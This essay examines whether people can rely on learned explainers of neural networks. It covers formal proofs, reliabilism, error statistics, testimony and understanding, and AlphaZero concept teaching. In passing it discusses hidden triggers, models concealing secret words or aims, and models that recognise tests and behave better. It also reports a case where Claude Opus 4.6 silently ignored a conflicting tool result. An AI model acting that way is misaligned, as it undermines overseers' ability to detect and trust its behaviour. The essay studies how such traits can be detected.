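A proof covers only what someone has stated formally. "The largest of four numbers" has an exact definition, but nobody has a comparable definition of "does not deceive its users". Gross and colleagues also weight every input equally. Even if they guaranteed 99.99% accuracy, the network could do anything on the remaining 1,677 inputs, and any one of those could be a hidden trigger.

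Heuristic explanations have a similar gap. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes the objection that an explanation of why a model performs well may leave out the model's hidden aim, because the aim doesn't affect performance. The explanation would somehow have to cover the aim without also covering countless other facts that don't affect performance.

A proof can also be valid without helping anyone understand the network. The record of 140 trillion operations proves a network's exact accuracy, but it does not show how the network finds the largest number. For the shorter proofs, the researchers already understood the network and used that understanding to write C. They learned a few details from the results, such as that one path through the network hardly depends on the last number, but they report no qualitatively new insights. If a learned explainer one day wrote both the explanation and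 the proof, people could check the guarantee even if they could not follow the explanation.

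## Relying on an explainer that nobody understands

Guarantees like those of Gross and colleagues exist only for very small networks, so anyone who uses an explainer on a large one has to rely on it without a proof. Hankins thought such reliance could only be provisional, because nobody understands the explainer either. Philosophers had already faced this problem with computer simulations, which run far more steps than anyone can check. Some concluded that reliability can take the place of understanding.

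### Opacity and reliability

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, gave the usual definition of epistemic opacity in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given human nature. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) take these elements to be the steps of a justification, so that a process is opaque to people who cannot access and check all of its steps. The same process can be opaque to one person and not to another. For example, someone who knows how a computer's circuits work can justify every step of a machine-code program that prints "hello world", so the program is not opaque to them.

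Humphreys at first attributed the opacity of computations to their speed. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, quotes a 2004 passage in which Humphreys imagines making a computation transparent by slowing it down until a person could examine each step. Since computations are only useful when they are fast, Humphreys concluded that computational science must stop insisting on transparency. This account fits simulations better than neural networks, because a person with unlimited time could check every multiplication in a network and still not know what procedure the multiplications carry out. By 2021 Humphreys was using a separate term for networks, "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that the features a network constructs may stand for quantities that have no clear meaning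 to scientists in the field.

Durán and Formanek hold that people can be justified in believing a result without being able to survey every step behind it. If they had to survey every step, they could not justifiably believe most simulations. This position builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer does not know how the process works. In Goldman's example, a reliable espresso machine that has made one good cup will probably make another, and is more likely to do so than an unreliable machine that made a good cup by luck. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, applies the same reasoning to the results of reliable simulations, and Durán later extended it to other algorithms. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI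 Interactions* (2026) describes the resulting reasons for belief as defeasible, meaning that later evidence can overturn them.

Someone still has to establish whether a simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world, comparisons with differently built models, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert judgement. They consider expert judgement rather weak by itself. Tests on planted secrets are learned explainers' closest equivalent to the first source.

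The evidence may itself come from something opaque or unreliable. For example, a simulation that needs random numbers is no good if the program supplying them is faulty. Goldman's theory does not require anyone to check for this, but Durán and Formanek require a researcher who considers a testing procedure reliable to give reasons. Those reasons may rest on further procedures, and Durán and Formanek admit in a footnote that they cannot say where this chain ends.

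Reliabilism therefore does not remove Hankins's regress, but at each step people have to ask whether a test works instead of whether anyone understands the thing tested. That is sometimes easy to answer. A researcher who trained a model to hide the word "leaf" can check an oracle's answer against that word without another explainer. The regress ends there for that question, but not for questions about traits that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

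### Microscopes and medicines

People have often relied on instruments before they had a correct theory of them. The book *Micrographia* made light microscopes popular in 1665 (Peckham, 2024, *What is a microscope?*). The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, supposes that no one understood how microscopes work before the physicist Ernst Abbe, who was born in 1840. Earlier users assumed that the ordinary laws of refraction explained the image. Abbe showed that the image depends on diffraction, the way light spreads when it passes fine structures.

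The example only partly supports reliabilism. Peckham also writes that Abbe's theory was key to building microscopes reproducibly, so without it people could use a good microscope but could not dependably make another. Users could also check a microscope by looking at something just visible to the naked eye and comparing the two views. Researchers can check an explainer in a similar way with planted secrets, but a poor explainer's errors may be harder to notice than the blur a poor lens usually produces, because its false descriptions may be clear and detailed. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new. If so, the history of instruments cannot settle whether researchers can rely on an explainer they do not understand.

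Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that people should test networks instead of explaining them to users. They give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. Clinical trials established that the drug works, and Afroogh and colleagues want experts in each field to certify networks in a similar way.

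They also argue that explanations simple enough for users cannot be faithful. They cite a study of 457 clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased model that came with explanations. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias, but they may not have caused the drop, since the biased advice could have caused it on its own.

Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers earlier criticism of this kind by arguing that science often progresses through simplifications. An approximate explanation can be worth having if people acknowledge its limits and test what follows from it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) likewise calls the supposed trade-off between opacity and understanding controversial. Oh relies on computational reliabilism, but also notes the main obstacle to using it here. Researchers rarely have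 a ground truth for explanations, and without one they cannot count how often an explainer is right.

Afroogh and colleagues are persuasive about users who only need to know whether a network's answers are good. They also accept that explanations help developers find technical faults. But their comparison with medicine fails when the concern is a hidden trait. A language model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, which a drug in a trial cannot do. Testing the model's answers would then miss the trait, but an explainer might find it.

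### Rare errors and missing reasons

Humphreys came to criticize relying on success rates alone. In a 2020 talk, he argued that a few errors can undermine a good record if they are serious enough. Suppose a face recognition program has always identified the right suspect but then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. The error hardly changes the success rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be a reason to stop treating the program as reliable.

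Durán agrees that this is a serious challenge and proposes several conditions for meeting it. If two independent runs under similar conditions produce the same serious error, the error is very unlikely to be bad luck, and the program probably has a systematic fault. This test is hard to apply to explainers, because someone must already know that the answer is wrong. A program that is reliable for bare faces may not be reliable for faces in surgical masks, so users should suspend their trust when people start wearing masks.

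Some errors occur because nobody thought of the relevant check. NarxCare, a program that looks for drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. For such gaps, Durán proposes scientific debate and closer scrutiny of critical cases, which he calls a partial return to a human-centred theory of knowledge. This concedes something to Hankins, because people need to understand the subject, though not the program, to notice what the tests left out.

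Other critics think that even a perfect record would not be enough. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends the view that people need access to the reasons for their beliefs, and argues that reliability alone cannot explain how human knowledge accumulates. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists can hold a colleague responsible for a claim, but not an opaque program. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out that someone who asks why their credit card application was rejected wants a justification, not just a causal account.

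How much these objections matter depends on who is using the explainer. An engineer looking for a fault does not need the explainer's reasons if its hints are often right. A rejected applicant does need reasons, and is badly placed to judge how often the explainer is right. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) says ordinary people cannot be expected to evaluate a model's reliability, because this takes statistical and computational expertise. It assigns the task to developers and the authorities that use the model. According to *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, those responsible for a system cannot simply assume its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

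### What a track record supports

Suppose an explainer has answered n questions and got every one right. If it fails with probability p on each question, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 questions without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If it were higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

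This evidence is useful, but researchers need much more of it when errors are serious. To bring the limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, they would need three million questions with known answers and no failures. An auditor of a large model might well generate a million descriptions, and even a failure rate of 0.1% would make about 1,000 of them false. The learned explainers tested so far are far from error-free. Torrielli and colleagues' oracles, for instance, gave the right secret word in fewer than half of their free answers.

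A large number of questions can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Torrielli and colleagues asked each oracle 6,000 questions, but these involved only 20 secret words, and accuracy could differ tenfold between words. If an oracle had answered all 6,000 correctly and the questions were independent, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 0.05%. But if an oracle either can or cannot detect a given word, however the question is put, there were only 20 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 14%.

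The calculation also assumes that future questions resemble the ones already asked. An oracle's record on secret words does not show how reliable it is at finding a hidden aim, just as a record with bare faces does not extend to masked ones. Extending the record requires an argument that the cases are similar, and nobody yet knows how good that argument is for natural traits.

### When two explainers agree

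It is natural to ask a second explainer to confirm what the first one found. Suppose each is wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If they always make the same errors, both are wrong 10% of the time, and the second explainer adds nothing. In general,

chance that both are wrong = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A user who sees two matching answers wants to know how likely it is that the shared answer is wrong:

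| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Shared answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Durán and Formanek describe a comparison of this kind between two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other represented whole populations and the travel between them. They predicted similar peak times, but the population model predicted 5 to 10% more people infected, which the researchers attributed to its assumption that people mix evenly. The comparison was informative because the simulations were built differently. Durán and Formanek say that such comparisons require changing a model's structure, not just its settings. The two simulations still shared their starting conditions, so an error there could have affected both.

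Many learned explainers fall short of this standard because they begin as copies of the target. Two activation oracles made from one model start with the same architecture and the same learned information, including any errors. When an activation does not contain the answer, both may make the same guess. Training on a target that hides something can add another shared error. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles learned to leave out the secret word of the model they were trained on, so two such oracles could both report finding nothing. The two halves of a natural language autoencoder are also copies of the target, so a good reconstruction does not independently confirm the description.

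Checking an explainer's descriptions with a differently built method gives them better support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and looked back at that answer instead of the tool's result. The researchers then traced how sparse autoencoder entries influenced the answer. An entry for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed an entry for numbers ending in 92 that was active on the tool's output.

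The tracing used the same target but did not rely on a copy of it to write a plausible story, so the two methods are unlikely to have failed in the same way. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The tracing supports the account of the arithmetic but does not test this interpretation.

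### Finding faults instead of certifying networks

In his post on Conscious Entities, Hankins credits Kim with the modest aim of picking out networks that are definitely unreliable. An explainer can be useful for that even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose 5% of 1,000 networks are faulty, and the explainer flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
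| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged networks are faulty, so a flag is right about 30% of the time. A flag alone is not enough reason to reject a network, but it helps people decide which networks to examine. They can examine 135 instead of 1,000 and still find four fifths of the faulty ones. A pass lowers the risk of a fault from 5% to 1.2% (10 out of 865), which may still be too high for a network that controls something dangerous.

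The results depend heavily on how common faults are. If only 0.5% of the networks were faulty, the same explainer would flag about four faulty networks and 100 sound ones, so only 4% of its flags would be correct.

People also need to trust an explainer more when it reports no fault than when it reports one. They can often confirm a reported fault without relying on the explainer any further, but a report of no fault gives them nothing specific to check, so they have only the explainer's record to go on. Hankins expected people to recognise, in particular, when a network uses a clue that tracks the right answer unreliably or when the examples it learned from contain an unnoticed problem.

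Some early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in other languages. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This hint led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to the problem, which was training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers.

Anyone who can read both languages can see what is wrong with such an example. The verbalizer is opaque and its claims are often false, but that no longer matters once people can inspect the data. The verbalizer only suggested where to look, and a wrong suggestion would have wasted some of the researchers' time. The data do not quite prove the whole explanation, because the faulty examples may not have caused the behaviour. Retraining the model without them and checking whether the behaviour disappears would be a stronger test.

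Some of the 95 sound networks that the explainer flagged in the example above might look faulty only because their methods are too complex for people to grasp, which is the possibility that worried Hankins. He thinks people are probably justified in calling a network faulty if they understand what is going wrong.

People can also test a suspicion that an explainer raises. Durán mentions a well-known classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on snow in the background. To check for this fault, someone can show the network huskies in snow. If it calls them wolves, the fault is real. If it keeps getting them right, the snow probably matters less than the explainer suggested. This test works when people can get the right answers without the network. If a network predicts something that nobody else can predict, people may have to wait and see whether its strange method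 keeps working.

In a May 2025 post, Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of networks, argued that such research will not reliably find deceptive AI, partly because failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He still considered it worth having as one safeguard among several. A second safeguard adds more if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose a second check, like the explainer, misses 20% of faulty networks. If its misses are independent of the explainer's, two of the 50 faulty networks will pass both, but if it misses the same networks, ten will.

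## Whether understanding can be passed on by telling

An explainer could make only true statements and still leave its users with information they do not understand. Hankins meant this when he said that understanding just has to happen. Philosophers disagree about whether human speakers can give their hearers understanding through testimony, which means telling people things that they then believe on the speaker's word. Some also ask whether a speaker who lacks understanding can produce it in others. The dilemma depends on that question, because nobody understands a newly trained network.

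### Knowing the reason without understanding it

The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so in terms of what a person can do. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes her list of six abilities. If q is the reason why p is so, someone who understands why p can:

- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain why p in their own words
- conclude from q that p is true, or probably true
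- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case
- give q as the explanation when told that p
- give the right explanation when told of a similar case

Boyd also quotes an example from Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down because of faulty wiring, and the owner tells his young son so. The boy believes his father but has no idea how faulty wiring could cause a fire. He can answer "faulty wiring" when asked why the house burned down, so he may seem to have the fifth ability. But he could not follow an explanation that mentioned overheating, or give one in his own words. He would not worry about damaged wiring in a neighbour's house, and if a frayed lamp cable set a curtain alight, he would not suspect the cable.

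Someone who hears that a language model answered "Mary" because of head 9 in layer 9 may be in the boy's position. They might be able to give the right reason without knowing what the model would do if the sentence contained a third name.

Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts that the example separates knowledge from understanding. Hills thinks most people find it natural to say that someone knows why something is so but does not understand why. Hazlett replies that the boy could just as naturally say he doesn't really *know* why the house burned down. But whichever word we use, the father can do things that the boy cannot, and telling the boy the cause did not give him those abilities.

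### The pessimists' argument

Hazlett calls philosophers pessimists if they think that testimony cannot transmit understanding in the way it transmits knowledge, and optimists if they think it can. The pessimists' argument, which Boyd and Hazlett attribute mainly to Linda Zagzebski and Hills, runs roughly as follows:

1. Testimony gives the hearer a belief, along with a warrant for holding it.
2. Understanding also requires a grasp of how facts are connected, which consists of abilities like those on Hills's list.
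3. A speaker cannot give anyone this grasp, because it is the hearer's own achievement.
4. So testimony can at most prepare the hearer to understand.

Zagzebski, quoted by Boyd, writes that "the person's own mind has to do the 'work' of understanding". According to Hazlett, Hills holds that the abilities needed for understanding come from practice. *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (Malfatti 2019) illustrates the idea with a football player who listens carefully to advice about penalty kicks and believes all of it. The player still has to leave the bench and kick the ball to learn how to score.

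The most common evidence for pessimism comes from teaching. Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, recalls lectures on anomalous monism, a theory of the mind, by a professor who understood it well. The professor's statements about the theory were accurate, and Gordon trusted the professor and believed them, but understood the theory only after going home and drawing diagrams. Knowledge is usually easier to pass on. If someone who knows that it is hot outside says so, a hearer with no reason to doubt it knows it too.

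Gordon's example shows that a speaker's understanding and a hearer's trust are not always enough for the hearer to understand, but it does not rule out the speaker helping. Zagzebski herself says that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding, and Gordon discusses how a speaker's questions can remove something that blocks the hearer. A pessimist can therefore accept that explainers are possible and regularly lead people to understand, and deny only that the explainer's statements supply the last step.

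### What the optimists reject

Boyd accepts that hearers have to grasp things for themselves but holds that they can still get understanding directly from testimony. Even to gain knowledge from testimony, a hearer has to know the concepts involved and make sense of the words. Sometimes that is also enough for understanding. For example, someone who is told that you play the video game Pong by moving the paddle to hit the square understands how to play as soon as they understand the sentence.

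Other things are easy only for people with the right background. Boyd imagines an experienced boxer who has always fought right-handed opponents. Someone tells her that fighting a left-hander is the same, except that she has to counter the left instead of the right. She can fit this into what she already understands, while a beginner might need weeks of sparring.

One objection to such cases is that understanding has to be an achievement, and Pritchard counts a success as an achievement only if it overcomes a significant obstacle or uses a significant ability. Boyd replies with Pritchard's own example, a long putt that is easy for the golfer Tiger Woods but is still an achievement because he overcame the obstacles while learning to play. The boxer's training counts in the same way. If Pong is too easy to count as understanding, Boyd can drop that example and keep the boxer. He also allows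 that people may be unable to get understanding from testimony when the subject is hard for them, so Gordon's lectures are not a counterexample to his view.

Paulina Sliwa, another optimist, rejects the contrast between knowledge and understanding. Hazlett cites her work when he asks whether anyone can know why something is so without understanding why. If knowing why and understanding why are the same, and people can learn why something is so by testimony, then they can gain understanding by testimony. But Boyd points out that even if understanding is a kind of knowledge, it might be a kind that testimony cannot transmit, as some philosophers say of moral knowledge.

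According to Hazlett, Stephen Grimm is an optimist who agrees with the pessimists that understanding is an ability. Anyone who holds both views has to reject the premise that a speaker cannot pass on abilities. Hazlett grants that premise for the sake of argument, but disputes Hills's claim that abilities come only from practice. He says that anyone who hears the cook Jacques Pépin's method for testing meat can test a steak correctly at the first attempt. The method is to touch the thumb lightly to the index finger and press the muscle below the thumb, which then feels like rare meat. Adding the other fingers one at a time gives the feel of medium rare, medium and well-done meat. Like Boyd's boxer, however, the listener adds a piece of information to an existing ability, here the ability to compare things by touch.

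Hazlett himself mainly objects to the premise that understanding consists of abilities. He thinks the abilities result from understanding. People can predict the effects of a climate policy *because* they understand why the climate is changing. Similarly, anyone who knows a fact can infer what obviously follows from it. A speaker can transmit that knowledge even though they cannot transmit the ability to infer.

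This objection makes little practical difference to an explainer. If the abilities follow from understanding, someone who lacks them has probably not understood, so Hills's list is a reasonable test even if Hazlett is right.

Hazlett also thinks that pessimists picture testimony too simply, as a speaker stating one proposition and a hearer believing it. People also explain things by making comparisons and answering questions. Hitchcock, for example, supposedly explained suspense by comparing a hidden bomb that goes off, which merely surprises the audience, with one that never does, which keeps them in suspense. Hazlett argues that a hearer can accept such an explanation on the speaker's word. The hearer would give it up on learning that the speaker was not credible, can refer doubters to the speaker for the evidence, and may blame the speaker if it turns out to be wrong.

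The pessimists and optimists are not far apart. The pessimists' best examples are about beginners, such as the boy and the philosophy students, while the optimists' best examples are about easy facts or people who already know the subject. Both sets of examples are compatible with the view that testimony produces understanding when the hearer can already do most of what that understanding requires.

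### Teachers who do not believe what they teach

For the sake of discussion, Boyd assumes that speakers must understand what they help others to understand. Jennifer Lackey had already challenged the same assumption about knowledge. In her example, which Gordon quotes, Stella is a teacher who believes in creationism on religious grounds. She recognises that the scientific evidence is against her but thinks she has a duty to teach what it supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and, Lackey argues, come to know it, even though Stella does not know it herself because she does not believe it.

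Malfatti extends this to understanding with the case of Lilith, a science teacher who denies that people are causing climate change. When her school asks her to give a seminar on the subject, she reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and explains to her students how greenhouse gases warm the planet. She does not tell them her own opinion, that the warming is natural and will reverse.

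Malfatti's argument depends on a distinction between understanding a theory and understanding the phenomenon that the theory is about. Nobody has to believe a theory to understand it. Historians can understand Ptolemy's account of the planets, for instance, though they know it is false. Malfatti proposes that a person understands a theory if they:

- know which statements belong to it
- know how these statements depend on one another
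- can reason within the theory
- can use it to make predictions
- know what the world would be like if it were true
- know which mechanisms, according to the theory, produce what people observe

Lilith meets all six conditions. On a school trip to the Alps, she could point to a retreating glacier and tell her students that it will be gone in about 100 years unless emissions fall. She therefore understands the theory of human-caused climate change.

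But Malfatti denies that Lilith understands climate change itself. Many philosophers would say she does not understand it because her beliefs about its causes are false. Others do not think understanding always requires true beliefs. The ideal gas model, for example, helps people understand real gases although it describes molecules that have no size and do not attract one another. Malfatti argues that these philosophers should also deny that Lilith understands it, because she knows of a better-supported theory and has no answer to it, and because she disagrees with nearly all the experts, who have seen more evidence than she has.

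Lilith does not believe the theory, but Malfatti argues that she can still lead her students to believe it. In class she says that human activity is warming the planet, without adding "according to the theory". The students assume that she means what she says, and they believe her. They now understand the theory, as she does, and also believe it, so they understand climate change even though their teacher does not.

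One objection is that Lilith only passes on what climate scientists already understood. Malfatti replies with another story, in which Lilith's sister studies a growing rat population in southern India that no other scientist has thought worth attention. Lilith uses the theory to work out that rising temperatures and water shortages have killed off the cats that hunted the rats. If she is right and tells her students, they are the first people to understand why there are so many rats.

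Malfatti concludes that speakers can intentionally produce in others an understanding of a phenomenon that they do not understand themselves, provided they understand the theory or other representation they use to explain it. This seems right for Lilith, but she lacks only belief. She makes all the connections herself, including the one between the climate and the rats, so her case does not show that a speaker who could not make them could produce the same understanding.

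Lilith also has to do more than Stella. The students can know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus* if Stella reliably says true things and they have reason to believe her. Lilith has to be reliable too, and she has to answer questions and work out which mistaken assumption keeps a student from seeing a connection. Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, adds that neither teacher would teach that the Earth is flat if the principal asked her to, because both are committed to following the best available evidence.

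### Who has to understand the network

Users of an explainer can understand the target network even if the explainer's builders do not. Malfatti's condition applies to the speaker, and the builders tell users nothing about the target. With a hand-written explainer, there is hardly a speaker. When Kim's eye doctor saw that a network gave too much weight to a type of aneurysm, the program had only computed a numerical score. The doctor knew roughly what the score measured, which was enough for her to make the connection with the disease herself.

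A learned explainer that writes in English is more like a speaker, and some philosophers think a speaker can pass on understanding without understanding anything. Baggio, in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, compares the teachers Stella and Lilith with an imaginary medical program that has no beliefs. The program suggests a rare neurological disease that a patient's doctors had overlooked and a test that could confirm it. Baggio argues that it can produce knowledge or understanding in the doctors, as the teachers do in their students, because a source only has to be competent at processing and conveying information. But the doctors can make the connections that the program leaves out because they already understand medicine, so the example is weaker evidence about listeners who can't.

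For such listeners, it matters whether a learned explainer meets Malfatti's condition, which would require it to understand its own account of the target. Some of her criteria require a speaker to be aware of something. If that awareness requires a conscious point of view, perhaps no language model meets them. Other criteria concern reasoning and prediction, which people can test from the outside.

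Agents that run experiments do best on these criteria. The agent built by Haklay and colleagues tested its account of an attention head on new kinds of sentence, which is a fair example of using an account to make predictions. HYVE's planned test of the spam component was worse, because HYVE had not identified a prediction that would distinguish its hypothesis from others.

Natural language autoencoders show less sign of meeting the condition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoders' descriptions sometimes contained contradictory claims. A speaker who knew how the claims depended on one another would have noticed the contradictions. A verbalizer also only writes descriptions, so a user cannot ask it what would follow if one of them were true. An activation oracle answers questions, so a user could ask it several related ones and check whether the answers are consistent.

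Even a learned explainer that met the condition could leave its users without any understanding of the target. A reader could follow Claude's clear, coherent account of how it added 36 and 59, repeat it in other words and apply it to new sums. That reader would understand the school method of addition and believe that the network used it, but would not understand the network, which had worked out the answer differently. Lilith's students would be in the same position if the theory she taught them were wrong. A simplified account may still be useful, as the ideal gas model is, but Claude's account described a different procedure.

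Malfatti's condition matters less for people who already know something about neural networks. In a note, she sets aside hearers who partly understand the subject, because they can learn from a speaker who merely knows, or correctly believes, the relevant facts. The researchers who found out why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages were hearers of this kind. They knew how faulty training examples can produce such habits, so they did not need the verbalizer to make that connection.

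Researchers who repeat an agent's experiments depend even less on the agent's understanding. They no longer take the explanation on the agent's word, so by Hazlett's criteria they are not relying on testimony. The pessimists' argument therefore does not apply to them.

A doctor or a rejected loan applicant usually lacks this background and needs an explainer that can adjust to them. Malfatti tested ChatGPT for a similar ability by writing that she had seen wild flamingos at Lake Constance and adding "Weird, right?" Without being asked for an explanation, the program suggested that the birds had strayed while migrating, escaped from captivity or been released on purpose. When she asked how to explain this to a four-year-old, it compared the flamingos to people on a trip. Malfatti found that the program behaved like someone who could see things from her point of view, but she does not conclude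 that it can. A learned explainer could similarly adapt its account of a network to different users, but this would also make a false account easier to follow.

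## What people have learned from explanations of neural networks

Researchers can test for understanding by giving people new cases before and after they see an explanation, if understanding consists of abilities like those on Hills's list or at least produces them. In one such test, four of the world's best chess players studied ideas that researchers had found inside a chess program.

### Chess ideas from inside AlphaZero

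AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and now plays better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and its search follows promising moves several turns ahead. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including Kim, looked in the network's activations for concepts that human players lack. They had released an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

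Concept activation vectors need pictures of stripes or some other known concept, but nobody can collect examples of a concept that nobody knows. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead. From a given position, the search finds a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers assumed that some idea is more strongly present along the preferred line, and that the network represents this idea as a direction v in its activation space. A program then looks for a v that satisfies

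v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of a rejected one, and the dot has the same meaning as in TCAV's formula. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) after the first preferred move and (1, 2) after the first rejected one. The direction (1, 0) gives 3 and 1, so it passes, while (0, 1) gives 1 and 2 and fails. The program looks for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most of its entries at zero. It also compares the preferred line with several rejected ones to rule out accidental matches.

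The researchers searched layers in which AlphaZero's games produced more independent directions than games between human grandmasters. In one layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and the human games produced 7,857. Most of the directions the researchers found were useless for teaching, so they applied two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

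The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction from a limited number of typical directions, taken either from human games or from AlphaZero's:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If a concept's error is 0.5 on the grandmaster games and 0.2 on AlphaZero's, its novelty is 0.3. A concept passed only if the error was smaller on AlphaZero's games for every number of typical directions the researchers allowed. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 after both filters. A positive novelty score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of grandmaster games, but a person may still have thought of it before.

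### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

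| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually avoid this exchange because the queen is worth more than both together. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the last four.

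Four people are a very small sample. If the teaching had no effect and each player were equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The players improved on eight of 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but this error looks too small. Since scores can only change by whole puzzles, those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. The average gain would still be more than twice this larger error, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

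The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Grandmasters who had spent the same time on random positions from AlphaZero's games might also have improved, by learning to expect counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players look for such moves anyway. They used random positions as a comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters, so we can't tell how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from the concepts.

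Nobody put the concepts into words for the players. The method produces a direction and a set of positions. The researchers wrote their own descriptions of what the positions illustrate, but they say these descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, and that it is not immediately clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. The grandmasters showed one ability on Hills's list, drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. One of them explained the point of a particular move very well, but nobody tested whether the players could explain a concept.

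The scores also don't show whether the players learned about the network or about chess, because AlphaZero's move is both the program's output and, usually, a very good move. Still, the researchers did not know the concepts before they extracted them. If the improvement was due to the concepts, people learned something from the network that its builders did not already know. But the players were experts and had to work out the common idea for themselves, so we can't infer much from the study about what a beginner could learn this way.

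### Predicting what a network will do

Most studies of what people learn from explanations test whether people can predict a network's output on new inputs, which demands less than fully understanding the network. A network is called simulatable if a person can make these predictions. Researchers usually have people predict outputs with and without explanations, and take the difference in accuracy as a measure of what the explanations taught them.

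Hase and Bansal used two versions of this test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). In forward simulation, people study some inputs with the network's outputs and explanations, then predict the output for different inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. The networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

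Earlier studies had often made the task too easy. Some asked people to predict the network's output for an input while showing them an explanation of that same input, which could give away the answer. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the network was right and wrong equally often, because otherwise people could predict its output well by just working out the correct answer themselves.

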